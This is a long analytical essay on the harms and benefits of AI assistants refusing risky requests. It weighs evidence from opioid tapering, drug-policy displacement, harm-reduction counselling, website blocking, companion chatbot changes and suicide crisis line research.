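Trusted Contact also warns the user before it notifies anyone. Because it is optional, people who fear an alert can leave it off and keep talking, so it probably doesn't make users much less candid. But then it can't alert anyone if they are at risk. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told MPR News that users can also get around it by opening another account with no contact attached. Wilcox would prefer a trained person to join the conversation. That person could act on a disclosure directly, although users might be just as guarded if they knew a stranger could appear. OpenAI told the programme that adoption was good but gave no figures, and Chatterjee reported that nobody yet knew whether the feature was helping people at risk.

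Chat logs alone won't show whether people disclose less, because they don't contain what people decided not to type. Researchers would need a separate measure of risk, such as an anonymous questionnaire, completed the same evening, whose answers never reach the company. They could then randomly vary what users read about monitoring, much as Ford and colleagues varied what the doctor said, and compare what people tell the chatbot with what they report privately. To study refusals, they could compare similar messages that a model happened to refuse or answer, as Kireyev did, and check whether refused users leave out more in later conversations.

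Researchers running such a study should also ask whether people confided in anyone else. If a clear alert policy led users to confide less in the chatbot and more in friends and therapists, that would support Reiley's view of what happened to her daughter. If they confided less in everyone, that would be a reason to base policy on Freedenthal's worry instead.

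## Do people who are turned away go to riskier sources?

The person with the bad back still wants the pills after both their doctor and the assistant have refused. If enough people in that position turn to a dealer, a forum or a less restricted chatbot, refusing them could cause more harm than it prevents.

Whether refusing reduces harm depends on how many people find another source and how much more dangerous it is. Suppose a service turns 100 people away and 80 of them get what they wanted somewhere else. Refusing reduces total harm only if the new source is, on average, less than 1.25 times as dangerous as the old one. If the new source is three times as dangerous, refusing increases total harm once more than a third of people switch. This calculation assumes that the people who give up come to no harm, which is too optimistic for anyone in withdrawal.

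Harm reduction workers expect many of their clients to continue a risky behaviour, so they try to make it less dangerous. Needle exchanges, for example, give clean syringes to people who inject drugs, which makes them less likely to catch blood-borne diseases. Many such services are "low-threshold", meaning that people can get help without stopping drug use or promising to stop. Los Angeles County Department of Public Health's *Harm Reduction Program and Treatment Agency Panel* (2024) lists other examples, including drop-in centres, drug test strips and naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses.

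Needle exchange is weak evidence about refusals, though, because the worker gives people what they came for. Better evidence comes from cases where a service refused a request and researchers recorded what happened next.

### When doctors stop prescribing opioids

Many American doctors have cut or stopped opioid prescriptions since 2016, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued a guideline urging caution in prescribing them. *The DEA would come in and destroy you* reports interviews with prescribers in West Virginia, many of whom believed that patients whose pills were cut off had turned to drugs such as heroin. One primary care doctor described patients who came asking for help after a year on heroin. But doctors are more likely to hear from patients who ended up in trouble than from those who coped.

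Coffin, Rowe and colleagues (2020), in *Illicit opioid use following changes in opioids prescribed for chronic non-cancer pain*, tested this belief on about 600 patients of public clinics in San Francisco. Interviewers helped patients recall their drug use since 2012 by using events such as a divorce or a house move as reminders. Other staff, who hadn't seen the interviews, took the prescriptions from medical charts. After adjusting for earlier drug use and other differences between patients, the odds of more frequent heroin use were 1.57 times as high after doctors stopped a prescription as for patients whose dose hadn't changed. The odds of more frequent use of opioid painkillers obtained without a prescription were 1.75 times as high.

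However, only nine of the 79 patients who used heroin during the follow-up period were using it for the first time. The others had presumably bought it before and knew where to get it. Someone who has only ever taken prescribed pills is probably much less likely to start using heroin.

Patients whose doctors raised the dose also used heroin more often afterwards, with a ratio of 1.67. Nobody had refused these patients anything, so worsening pain or growing tolerance may explain part of the pattern in both groups. Doctors also seem to have rarely offered a replacement, since only five of the 237 patients who lost a prescription at some point reported starting medication for opioid addiction within a year.

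In a much larger study, *Associations between stopping prescriptions for opioids, length of opioid treatment, and overdose*, Oliva, Bowe and colleagues (2020) examined the records of nearly 1.4 million US veterans, 2,887 of whom died from an overdose or suicide. Among veterans who had taken opioids for 30 days or less, those whose prescriptions ended died from these causes at 1.67 times the rate of those who continued. Among veterans who had taken them for more than 400 days, like the person with the bad back, the rate was 6.77 times as high.

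But a patient who has begun to misuse the pills, or whose life is in crisis, is more likely to lose the prescription and more likely to die whether or not the doctor stops it. ACP Internist's *Stopping opioid treatment linked to increased risk of death* (2020) points out that the study could not account for why doctors stopped prescriptions, and Oliva and colleagues warn against treating the association between stopping and death as causal. Death rates also rose just after patients started opioids.

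Comparing patients with their own earlier selves reduces this problem. Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*, did this for 19,377 long-term opioid patients whose doctors had gradually lowered their dose. In the second year after the reduction began, episodes of overdose or withdrawal were 1.57 times as common as before it, and mental health crises were 1.52 times as common. This method accounts for lasting differences between patients, such as a history of depression, but some doctors may have lowered the dose because the patient was already getting worse.

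Other studies give a less alarming picture:

- *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* covers 415,123 periods of stable long-term treatment. Gradual reduction went with a small absolute rise in overdose or suicide, and abrupt stopping with no significant difference.
- In British Columbia, according to *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose*, stopping went with more overdoses, especially among people with a diagnosed opioid addiction. But gradual reduction went with fewer overdoses among people with that diagnosis who had not recently received addiction medication.
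- *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* concerns patients who had only recently reached high long-term doses. Those whose doctors began lowering the dose within three months had fewer overdoses over the next year.

Losing opioids is probably risky for people who have taken them for years or are addicted to them, but the risk to others is much less clear. It is also unclear how much of the risk comes from riskier sources, because a person can overdose on pills left over from an old prescription, and a suicide need not involve a supplier at all. Coffin and colleagues were the only researchers in these studies to ask patients what they took instead.

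Some patients may have lost their doctor as well as the drug. The CDC (2022) notes in its prescribing guideline that lowering a patient's dose has been associated with the patient's care ending afterward. Some patients may have left in anger, and some doctors may have dismissed them. A later death could result from losing the drug, losing the doctor, or both.

### A pill that was harder to crush

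In August 2010 Purdue Pharma stopped shipping the original version of OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller that releases its dose over 12 hours. People who misused it had learned to crush the pill and get the whole dose at once. Its replacement was hard to crush or dissolve but worked the same for patients who swallowed it whole. Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% over the next four years.

Heroin deaths more than tripled over the same period. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared US states to test whether the new pill was responsible. Starting the year after the change, heroin deaths rose most in states where OxyContin misuse had been most common, as would be expected if people were switching to heroin. Before 2010, heroin deaths had been almost the same in states with high and low misuse. Alpert and colleagues estimate that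 each percentage point by which the new pill cut OxyContin misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Applied to the whole country, this would explain up to 80% of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013.

Total overdose deaths, by their estimate, didn't change. The new pill probably prevented some deaths, and heroin caused about as many.

A small earlier survey, described by Alpert and colleagues, suggests how this could happen. It covered 153 OxyContin users in treatment programmes and how they had responded to the new pill. A third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of that third, nearly a quarter of everyone surveyed, had chosen heroin. Only 3% had stopped abusing drugs. According to research cited by Coffin and colleagues, injecting heroin carries three times the overdose risk of injecting prescription opioids. At that ratio, if a quarter of users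 switched to heroin, most of the benefit would be lost even if all the others stopped.

One competing explanation is that heroin became cheaper, purer and easier to find at about the same time, according to *The Opioid/Overdose Crisis as a Dialectics of Pain, Despair, and One-Sided Struggle*. The move to heroin also began before 2010, according to research cited in *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids*. But a nationwide fall in the price of heroin wouldn't explain why deaths rose most in states with a lot of OxyContin misuse, unless heroin also happened to spread fastest there. This comparison between states is better evidence of displacement than any of the studies of individual patients.

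It also roughly separates losing the drug from losing the relationship with whoever supplied it. Purdue changed the pill, no doctor had to dismiss a patient, and people still moved to heroin. This weighs against the view that abandonment drives people to riskier sources, because losing the drug seems to have been enough. But many people who misused OxyContin had no doctor supplying it, and nobody contacted them to offer something better when the pill changed, so the episode can't show whether such an offer would have helped.

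### Expelling patients for using drugs

Addiction programmes sometimes end the relationship with a patient by expelling them before treatment is complete, which American programmes call administrative discharge. *It's Time to Stop Kicking People Out of Addiction Treatment* (White, Scott and colleagues, 2005) argued against the practice. According to White, in *Stop kicking people out of addiction treatment*, programmes expelled 18% of the people they admitted, or 288,000, in the 2002 data. The usual reasons were using alcohol or drugs, breaking rules, for example by missing appointments, and not paying fees, according to Chestnut Health Systems' *Stop Kicking People out of Addiction Treatment (2020 Update)* (2020).

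Expelling someone from a drug treatment programme for using drugs is the closest medical equivalent of closing a chat or barring an account. The programme withdraws treatment because of the problem it was meant to treat. An assistant does much the same when it closes a conversation because the person sounds dangerous or suicidal.

But the number of expulsions doesn't show where these people went. White thinks they often had the most severe addictions and the least support from anyone else. If so, they would probably have done worse than other patients even if they had stayed, so simply comparing the two groups would exaggerate the harm of expulsion. They would also have been the least able to find other help.

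A programme has reason to expel a patient who brings drugs into a residential unit, because that patient endangers the others. A chatbot mostly lacks this reason to cut off a user who keeps asking for a dealer, because the user is talking to it alone.

### Uruguay's counselling before and after abortion

Until 2012, Uruguayan law restricted abortion, and doctors had to refuse many patients who then obtained one without their help. Unsafe abortions caused 28% of the country's maternal deaths from 1995 to 1999, according to *Experience obtaining legal abortion in Uruguay*. Poor women were more likely to use dangerous clandestine methods.

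In response, an organisation called Iniciativas Sanitarias ("health initiatives") developed a form of counselling that began in 2001 at Pereira Rossell, a large women's hospital. The doctors couldn't lawfully perform an abortion, but they could see the woman before and after one. At the first visit, she could discuss her options and get accurate information about which methods were safer. She then made her own decision. If she ended the pregnancy, she did so outside the hospital and could come back to be checked for complications.

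Much of the advice concerned misoprostol, a drug that can end a pregnancy. *A harm-reduction model of abortion counseling about misoprostol use in Peru* describes it as safer and more effective than the other ways women try to induce an abortion themselves. *Abortion as empowerment* explains that health workers in Argentina later adopted the counselling and compared it to needle exchange. Some offered it openly and others in secret, until the province of Buenos Aires passed a law in August 2015 to introduce it at all of its primary care clinics.

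*Abortion rights are health care rights* credits Uruguay's model with a 29.4% fall in maternal mortality over the decade in which it was in use. This compares the country before and after, without another country or region to show what would have happened anyway. Uruguay has only about three and a half million people, so maternal deaths are few, and a handful more or fewer can change the rate a lot. Women across Latin America could also get misoprostol without seeing a counsellor, and some would have switched to it on their own.

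The counselling may well have helped a great deal, but it probably doesn't account for the whole fall in maternal deaths. If unsafe abortion caused 28% of maternal deaths, preventing all the deaths it caused would have lowered the total by 28%, and the reported fall is slightly larger. Either abortion's share had grown by the time the counselling began, or something else was also saving lives.

The number of abortions in the first year after legalisation gives some idea of how many women had been going elsewhere. *Report of the procedure of voluntary interruption of pregnancy* (Bentancor, Hernández and colleagues, 2016) counts 6,676 procedures nationally between December 2012 and November 2013. Legalisation may have changed how many women sought an abortion, but the earlier refusals had clearly not removed the demand.

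Uruguay's approach is the closest human case to an assistant that declines a task and stays with the person. It differs from most proposals for chatbots because the doctors refused to perform the abortion but told women how to have one more safely. That is more than a partial answer, since a woman could act on it. For the person with the bad back, the equivalent would be an assistant that won't help find a seller but explains how to lower the risk of a fatal dose, and asks the next day how they are. Uruguay's record supports combining practical information with continuing care, but it doesn't show that sympathy and a willingness to see the women again would have worked without the information.

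The doctors also refused because the law required it, not because they disapproved, so a woman had little reason to take the refusal as a judgement on her. An assistant that won't give a method of suicide is trying to prevent the act itself, so Uruguay's approach is much more useful for the person buying painkillers than for someone asking for such a method.

### When a website blocks people

Most of what researchers know about displacement online comes from studying pornography sites. Since 2023, 25 US states have passed laws requiring adult websites to check that visitors are over 18. Pornhub, the largest, blocked everyone in most of those states instead of checking ages, while its two main rivals ignored the laws.

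Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, tracked this with browsing records from a changing panel of about 550,000 adults. They compared states where Pornhub had just closed with states where it remained open. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the top 25 adult sites, 50 were on sites that never restricted access. The other 50 hours divided as follows:

| What happened to the time | Hours |
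|---|---|
| People got round the block with a VPN, which hides a user's location | 30 |
| People moved to a site that ignored the law | 10 |
| People stopped visiting adult sites for that time | 10 |

About four-fifths of the restricted viewing continued, mostly on the same sites. The viewing time that moved elsewhere went almost entirely to the two big rivals, and Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to obscure sites outside the top 25. However, the panel didn't capture private browsing, and it included no one under 18, the group the laws were meant to protect.

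Web searches show the same movement less precisely. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main compliant site had fallen by 51%, according to *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*. Searches for the main noncompliant site had risen by 48.1%, and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. The percentages have different baselines, so they can't show how much of the lost traffic went to the noncompliant site or to VPNs.

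A chatbot user has similar options. Rewording the request or opening a second account is like using a VPN, since the person gets what they want from the same source. Asking another well-known assistant is like visiting one of the rivals. Going to a dealer, or to a forum whose members encourage suicide, would do the most harm. The pornography study suggests that fewer people may do this than critics of refusals fear. But the people in that study had two large alternatives that would immediately give them what they wanted, while a person whom every major assistant refuses may have to look further.

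### Where chatbot users go

There is less evidence about chatbots, and most of it comes from companion apps. *Technically Love* (2026) examines Reddit posts about romantic relationships with AI. When users thought Character.AI or Replika had tightened its filters, they asked for or recommended other platforms, usually ones with looser rules on erotic content. Several people left a platform but kept using AI companions elsewhere.

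Some teenagers responded by leaving Character.AI instead. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) quotes one who complained that even hugs were getting blocked and said "it got too irritating and I ended up quitting". Another, who had once spent more than ten hours a day on the app, enjoyed it less after the developers banned violent content. Being driven away by a refusal might be the best outcome for someone who uses a chatbot too much. The posts don't show whether these teenagers went back to their friends or to another app.

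Reddit posts can show that both reactions happen, but not how common either is, or whether a new platform did anyone more harm.

There is even less evidence for general assistants. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees moved to another chatbot after a refusal, and Kireyev and Vitorino's model of market share implies that others would too, but not that they would move to a riskier source. It is also unclear how many people open a second account after a ban. A company could estimate this by matching devices or payment details, but published figures are hard to find.

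### How far the comparison goes

Dependence is the biggest difference between drugs and chatbots. Someone who has taken opioids for two years has a strong physical reason to keep looking after a refusal, but someone who asks an assistant how to copy a doctor's signature can drop the idea without becoming ill. The opioid studies therefore probably overstate how often an ordinary refusal sends people elsewhere. They apply better to the person with the bad back, who is dependent on the pills.

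But switching to another chatbot is cheaper and easier than switching to heroin. Buying heroin means finding a dealer and risking arrest, and few of the San Francisco patients who had never used it started. Trying another chatbot is often free and takes less than a minute. Since models differ considerably in what they refuse, a person who tries several has a fair chance of getting some help. People refused by a chatbot will therefore switch more often than patients refused drugs, though each switch will usually matter less.

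An assistant also controls much less of the supply than a doctor or a drug company does. A doctor who stops a prescription cuts off the patient's main source, but an assistant that refuses to name a seller doesn't remove any sellers, so a person who already knows one loses nothing. Answering would do the most harm to people who couldn't otherwise find what they want, and a refusal is most likely to stop those same people.

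### Losing the answer or losing the company

Those who think an assistant should keep talking to people after refusing a request need evidence that this makes them less likely to turn to something dangerous. Most of these cases can't provide that evidence, because some patients who lost their opioids also lost their doctors, people expelled from treatment lost both the treatment and the people providing it, and users of a video site had no relationship with it to begin with.

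Companion apps look more promising, because a company can remove a feature and leave the companion in place. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 30 cases in which a company changed, restricted or closed a companion. For 19 of these cases, they analysed about seven million posts and comments from related Reddit communities, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after. They used software to estimate how much of the writing expressed distress, and used three unrelated communities to account for general trends.

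Signs of anxiety, stress and suicidal thinking rose immediately after a typical change. Suicidal expression, loneliness and depression rose more when the company removed or heavily restricted something that supported the relationship. Reactions were also worse on several measures when the company offered no practical help with the change, such as a way to save old conversations or a chance to say goodbye.

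This doesn't clearly show that losing the relationship hurts more than losing a feature, because Do and colleagues classified all five cases in which companies only narrowed what a companion would discuss as breaks in the relationship. They reasoned that romance or intimacy may be what the relationship consists of. That makes sense for a romantic companion, but it means the study can't separate a companion that declines a subject and stays from one that has gone. The rise in distress may also partly reflect who was posting, since upset users are likely to write more in the days after a change.

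Do and colleagues describe an earlier study of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed down. Many spoke of the closure as a death, and they often tried to rebuild the same companion on another platform. They were looking for the company they had lost, though they hadn't asked for anything risky and no one had refused them. This suggests that ending a conversation can itself send some people elsewhere.

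How a company imposes a limit may therefore matter as well as the limit itself. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely heavily on companion chatbots, some users supported stronger protection for minors, including a ban on sexual material, but they objected to sudden, total restrictions that also took away the emotional support they relied on to cope.

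Research on medical patients could probably answer this more clearly than research on chatbots currently can. Some clinics stop a patient's opioids but keep treating the pain, while others dismiss the patient too. Researchers could compare patients who lost the same drug after a similar length of treatment, and see which ones later bought pills on the street. If those who kept their doctor did so less often, that would be decent evidence that a continuing relationship keeps people away from riskier sources, though some of the difference might come from clinics dismissing their most difficult patients.

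## What crisis lines have learned about staying on the line

Crisis line staff refuse several things that callers want, but they try to keep the caller talking, whereas doctors and websites often refuse people without trying to keep them from leaving. For this reason, and because researchers have listened to thousands of these calls, crisis lines are a closer test of how to refuse a request without ending the conversation than a clinic or a video site.

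A caller may want a promise of complete secrecy, which a 988 counsellor can't give. The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires staff to send emergency services, with or without the caller's consent, when someone is about to attempt suicide and nothing less drastic works. Other callers want the call to last all night, or the same counsellor every week, but crisis workers help people only on a "once-off and time-limited basis", according to *Patterns of Signs That Telephone Crisis Support Workers Associate with Suicide Risk*, and they don't provide therapy.

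Some callers want the counsellor to agree that death is the answer. A counsellor can decline without arguing, for example by saying that they don't want the caller to die and then asking what happened today. Most callers are at least somewhat open to that question. In *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 people who had called while suicidal, and only 17% said they had definitely wanted to die at the time.

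### What observers heard

Much of the evidence comes from silent monitoring, in which a researcher listens to a call without taking part and rates what both people do. Brian Mishara and colleagues used this method in the main early study, *Comparing models of helper behavior to actual practice in telephone crisis intervention* (2007), monitoring 2,611 calls to 14 centres in an American network. In a companion paper that year, they examined 1,431 crisis calls. Better outcomes were associated with empathy, respect, a supportive approach and working on the problem with the caller, but not with active listening, which includes restating what the caller has said.

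That result is awkward for chatbots, because a language model can restate a person's feelings endlessly without making progress. But nobody randomly assigned callers to warm or brisk helpers. It is easier to be warm to a caller who is already calming down, so the caller's improvement may explain some of the helper's behaviour.

*Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* reports that in Mishara's data, suicidal urgency fell for 16% of callers, stayed the same for 76% and seemed to get worse for 8%. It also notes that most helpline studies have relied entirely on observers' ratings, often on unvalidated scales. A rating at the end of a call can't show whether the call helped someone survive the night.

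In 723 of the 1,431 calls, helpers never asked whether the caller felt suicidal, according to a press report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Suicide help lines* (2007). They also put 72 callers on hold until the callers hung up, much as an assistant might repeat a canned line until the person gives up. Joiner et al. (2007) report that helpers knew that 159 callers were considering suicide and had chosen a method, but asked only 30 of them whether an attempt was already under way.

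### A trial of better training

In a stronger test in 2013, Madelyn Gould and colleagues studied Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST), a two-day course that teaches counsellors to ask about suicide, explore reasons for living and dying, and agree on a plan. They randomly assigned 17 crisis centres to receive the training in one of three periods, so centres still waiting could serve as a comparison. Observers rated 1,507 calls from 1,410 suicidal people without knowing which centre they were hearing or whether the counsellor had taken the course.

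Callers who spoke to counsellors trained in ASIST seemed less depressed, suicidal and overwhelmed by the end of the call. SPRC's *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014), a summary from an American suicide prevention centre, links these outcomes to longer calls and to more discussion of reasons for living, mixed feelings about dying, and friends or relatives who could help. Centres received the training in random order, so it probably caused the improvement. However, observers judged callers' feelings only by listening to the calls, and they couldn't tell whether the improvement lasted.

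The trial doesn't show which part of the training helped. Longer calls may have given counsellors time to do more, or callers may have stayed longer because the conversation was going well. Trained counsellors were no more likely than others to show empathy or establish rapport, although Mishara and colleagues had linked empathy to better outcomes. Perhaps most counsellors were already warm enough but lacked something useful to do next. The course didn't make them assess risk more thoroughly either.

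An AI company could copy this design fairly easily and, unlike the crisis centres, could change one behaviour at a time. It could train two versions of an assistant to decline the same requests, teach only one to ask users about their reasons for living and the support they already have, and randomly assign each conversation to one of them.

### What callers said afterwards

Gould's earlier *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007) followed callers after the call. Counsellors assessed 1,085 suicidal callers, and researchers reached 380 of them within three weeks. Intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain fell during the call. Hopelessness and pain kept falling in the following weeks, but intent to die did not, and 43% of those reached reported that suicidal thoughts had returned.

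In the 2025 study, 98% of callers said the call had helped them, and 88% said it had stopped them from killing themselves, at least a little. But 41% had had suicidal thoughts since the call. These callers had agreed to an interview after a completed call, so people who hung up angrily had little chance to take part.

The researchers also asked what the counsellor had done. Callers who felt more connected to the counsellor were less likely to report that suicidal thoughts had returned, and more likely to say the call had helped a lot. Among callers who had made a plan for any future crisis, 73% said the call had done a lot to stop them from killing themselves, compared with 57% of those without one.

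About half of the callers received a referral to mental health services. Referral was not clearly associated with any of the three outcomes: whether suicidal thoughts returned, whether the call stopped the caller from killing themselves, and how much the call helped. This is some evidence against the view that the phone number is the useful part of a reply, but it doesn't show that referrals are useless. Counsellors may have referred people with worse problems, and the interviews, an average of 13 days after the call, may have been too soon for treatment to help. The findings about connection have a similar weakness, because someone who left a call feeling better may remember the counsellor more kindly.

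Deaths are a better measure of whether a crisis line works than satisfaction, although they are harder to link to particular calls. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026), suicides among Americans aged 15 to 34 were 11% lower than projected between July 2022, when the three-digit number launched, and December 2024. The reduction was greater in the ten states with the highest uptake of calls. That pattern makes it more likely that the line helped, but it doesn't show whether the shorter number, the new text service or what counsellors said made the difference. Pew also notes that call centres lack data on what happens to people afterwards.

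### When the caller is in immediate danger

Staying on the line is hardest when the caller may die within hours. Crisis lines call it active rescue when they send the police or an ambulance without the caller's agreement. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) draws on 491 forms that 132 helpers at eight centres completed in 2012, one after each call in which they thought suicide was imminent.

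| What happened | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| The caller agreed to at least one step | 76.4% |
| The caller agreed to act to reduce the danger, such as by working on a safety plan | 43.6% |
| The caller agreed to a follow-up call from the centre | 28.9% |
| The caller agreed to emergency services | 19.1% |
| The helper sent emergency services without the caller's agreement | 24.6% |
| The danger fell enough that nobody needed to send emergency services | 39.1% |

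The rows overlap, since a caller could agree to several steps and a helper could still send an ambulance. Even so, most callers whom helpers thought close to death agreed to at least one step. This weakens the argument that a conversation with someone in serious danger can only end in a handover. But the helpers assessed their own work and used their own definitions of imminent danger.

In 99 of the calls, a suicide attempt was already in progress. Helpers sent emergency services without the caller's agreement in 47% of these and with it in 30%. In another 10%, the danger fell enough during the conversation that nobody needed to send help. Talking still helped at this stage, but it usually wasn't enough on its own.

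Before the network adopted a policy on imminent risk, helpers often neither sent help nor changed the caller's mind. Mishara's monitored calls included 33 suicide attempts in progress. Helpers were known to have sent help in six, and eight callers changed their minds. In the other 19, observers heard nothing that reduced the danger, which shows that an empathetic conversation can continue while someone is dying. The two studies used different methods, so the whole difference between them can't be attributed to the policy.

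The caller's relationship with the helper seemed to matter. Helpers used active rescue in 18% of calls when they thought the caller was well engaged, compared with 54% when they thought engagement was low. But a helper may describe a caller as unengaged because the caller refused every suggestion. Volunteers used active rescue in 43% of their calls, compared with 24% for paid staff, perhaps because volunteers were less skilled at reaching agreement or received harder calls.

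### Two policies on calling the police

988 treats active rescue, which means sending help against the caller's wishes, as a last resort. Its counsellors must ask about suicide in every conversation, and they must seek the caller's cooperation before resorting to active rescue. The centre then has to confirm that the emergency service reached the person, and a supervisor reviews the case. The network has since dropped the term "active rescue". Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry, that the revised policy was "not that different" in practice.

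Trans Lifeline, an American line run by and for transgender people, takes the opposite position. It will call the authorities only if the caller asks, if there is a credible threat to someone else, or if child abuse law requires it. According to Trans Lifeline's *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?*, callers often ask "Are you going to call someone if I tell you how I'm feeling?" and operators can generally answer no.

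The organisation argues that a rescue can increase the danger. The police may mistreat the caller, a visit may reveal to parents that their child is transgender, and a hospital bill may cost someone their home. It also sees routine rescue as handing callers to somebody else, which it thinks they generally don't want. The obvious drawback of its policy is that an operator won't send an ambulance to a caller who has taken an overdose and doesn't ask for one, even though the caller might have been grateful for it a week later.

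The two organisations also give different impressions of how common rescue is. Trans Lifeline calls it "very common" on American suicide lines. CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* reports that about 1% of calls ended in an involuntary rescue, according to data from Vibrant Emotional Health, which runs 988. But most callers are in no immediate danger, and about a quarter of those whom counsellors thought at imminent risk received emergency help without consenting to it. The 1% figure therefore understates the chance of involuntary rescue for callers at imminent risk, though it may reassure others.

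The rate also depends on the service and its definitions. *Psychiatric diagnoses, somatic disorders, and emergency dispatches* reports that 10.9% of Veterans Crisis Line contacts in one large sample led to an emergency dispatch. That sample covered only people with a recent medical visit, and the figure doesn't separate dispatches by consent. *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People* reports that helplines for young people also disagree about what counts as imminent risk, with each interviewee giving their own definition. An AI company that promises to intervene only in an emergency would have to decide what counts as one, which experienced crisis workers still disagree about.

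### Do rescued people call again?

Therapy clients hide suicidal thoughts because they fear being hospitalized, so fear of rescue might also deter people from calling a crisis line. Trans Lifeline surveyed about 800 transgender people in 2015, and roughly 70% had never called one. More than half of those said they would feel unsafe calling. About a quarter of respondents had dealt with police or emergency staff because of a crisis call. If that means a quarter of the whole sample, nearly all of the roughly 30% who had called a line had this experience, unless other people made some of the calls. The survey is therefore better evidence that people are afraid to call than of how often calls lead to rescue.

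People outside this group worry too. CBS News cites a survey in which around one in five American adults feared that using 988 could bring the police or force them into hospital. In *Use, Potential Use, and Awareness of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline*, only seven of 23 seriously distressed people who had used the line said they were very likely to use it again. That sample is tiny, and nobody linked the answers to rescue. Some people may have been put off by a long wait or an unhelpful counsellor.

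In the most favourable study, Gould and colleagues (2025) didn't approach callers who needed emergency services, so the 98% who found the call helpful include nobody to whom a counsellor had just sent an ambulance. Those callers could best answer the question, but studies that track whether rescued people call again are hard to find.

Such a study looks feasible, though. When the US government tested a new phone menu for 988, the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Decreasing abandonment of calls to the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* measured whether people connected by phone or text within 24 hours of a first call. Researchers could track callers for a year in the same way and compare those at similar risk who did and didn't receive an involuntary rescue. They would also need interviews, because a person who never calls again may have recovered, died or decided not to trust the line.

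### When a question sounds like a refusal

A person who needs help can hear a question as an obstacle. *When Words Fail* (Jack Whalen, Don Zimmerman and Marilyn Whalen, 1988) analyses an emergency call in Dallas from a man who wanted an ambulance for his stepmother. He seems to have expected to get one by reporting the problem and giving an address. The nurse who took the call had to decide whether the case qualified, so she kept asking what was wrong and wanted to speak to the patient. He grew angry and swore, she objected to his language, and they began to argue about the call itself. The ambulance set out late, and his stepmother died.

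In Whalen and colleagues' account of the delay, each person's behaviour made sense given what they thought the call was for, but each reply made the other person's behaviour look worse. They didn't blame the delay simply on a callous nurse or a rude caller. A single call that became known because it went so badly can't show how often questions delay help, but it does show how such a mistake can develop one turn at a time.

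In *Approaching Institutional Boundaries* (2022), Heidi Kevoe-Feldman and Clara Iversen compared how call-takers assist suicidal people on emergency lines and on suicide helplines. An emergency dispatcher talks mainly to find the person and keep them safe until someone arrives, while on a helpline the conversation is most of the help. The same question about pills in the house might therefore sound like screening from a dispatcher and concern from a counsellor.

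If the person with the bad back asks where to buy pills and the assistant responds by asking what the pills are for, the person may think the right answer will lead to a seller. The assistant could avoid this by refusing first and then asking. Once the person knows that no answer will lead to a seller, they have less reason to treat the question as a test. When someone has already taken an overdose, the assistant should tell them to call an ambulance before it asks anything that can wait.

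### Callers who ring every day

Crisis lines mostly plan for short, separate crises, but some people call every day. Samaritans, the British listening service, is designed for one-off support, yet many people use it repeatedly, according to *Talk Time Differences Between Interregional and Intraregional Calls to a Crisis Helpline*. Spittal and colleagues found in *Frequent Callers to Crisis Helplines* (2015) that fewer than 3% of callers to Lifeline, Australia's national crisis line, made about 60% of the calls.

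Some helpline workers have suspected frequent callers of being bored or manipulative. Others worry that limits ignore what these callers need and what they gain from calling. A service can limit calls without barring anyone. It might allow a person one call a day, keep each call to 20 minutes, or give all its counsellors the same short plan for that caller. The counsellor then declines a longer conversation today, but the person knows when they can call again. A sensible plan also makes an exception for immediate danger, because someone who has called 200 times about loneliness may next call after an overdose.

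In *Frequent Callers to Telephone Helplines* (2016), Pirkis and colleagues proposed going beyond limits on calls and offering frequent callers planned support from specially trained staff. This seems more likely to address the reason for the calls, though it comes close to the continuing care that crisis lines normally decline to provide. Trials comparing planned support with limits alone are hard to find, so services mostly rely on professional judgement.

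Crisis lines limit calls partly because another caller may be waiting. In a survey that Pew describes, 71% of responding 988 centres reported staffing problems. An AI assistant can talk to millions of people at once, so it can't justify a limit for the same reason. Its developer would have to show that the limit helps the user.

### Letters to people who had refused care

The best-known trial of staying in touch with patients is Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention* (2001). It followed 843 people whom San Francisco hospitals had admitted because they were depressed or suicidal, and who had then turned down further treatment or soon dropped it. Motto and Bostrom randomly chose about half to receive short letters at least four times a year for five years. The letters expressed hope that the person was well and invited a reply, but asked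 for nothing.

After two years, 1.8% of the people who received letters had died by suicide, compared with 3.5% of those who received none. The difference was statistically significant, but it came from only 23 deaths, so a few more or fewer would have changed it considerably. The gap later narrowed and had disappeared by year 14. Still, the trial used random assignment and counted deaths, which very little research on staying in touch has done.

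Later trials gave mixed results. *Suicide Prevention and Follow-Up Services*, a review, describes one postcard trial that found no significant difference in repeat attempts and another, in Iran, that found fewer attempts and less suicidal thinking. It also covers a French trial of 605 patients in which phone calls one and three months after discharge made no significant difference over 13 months.

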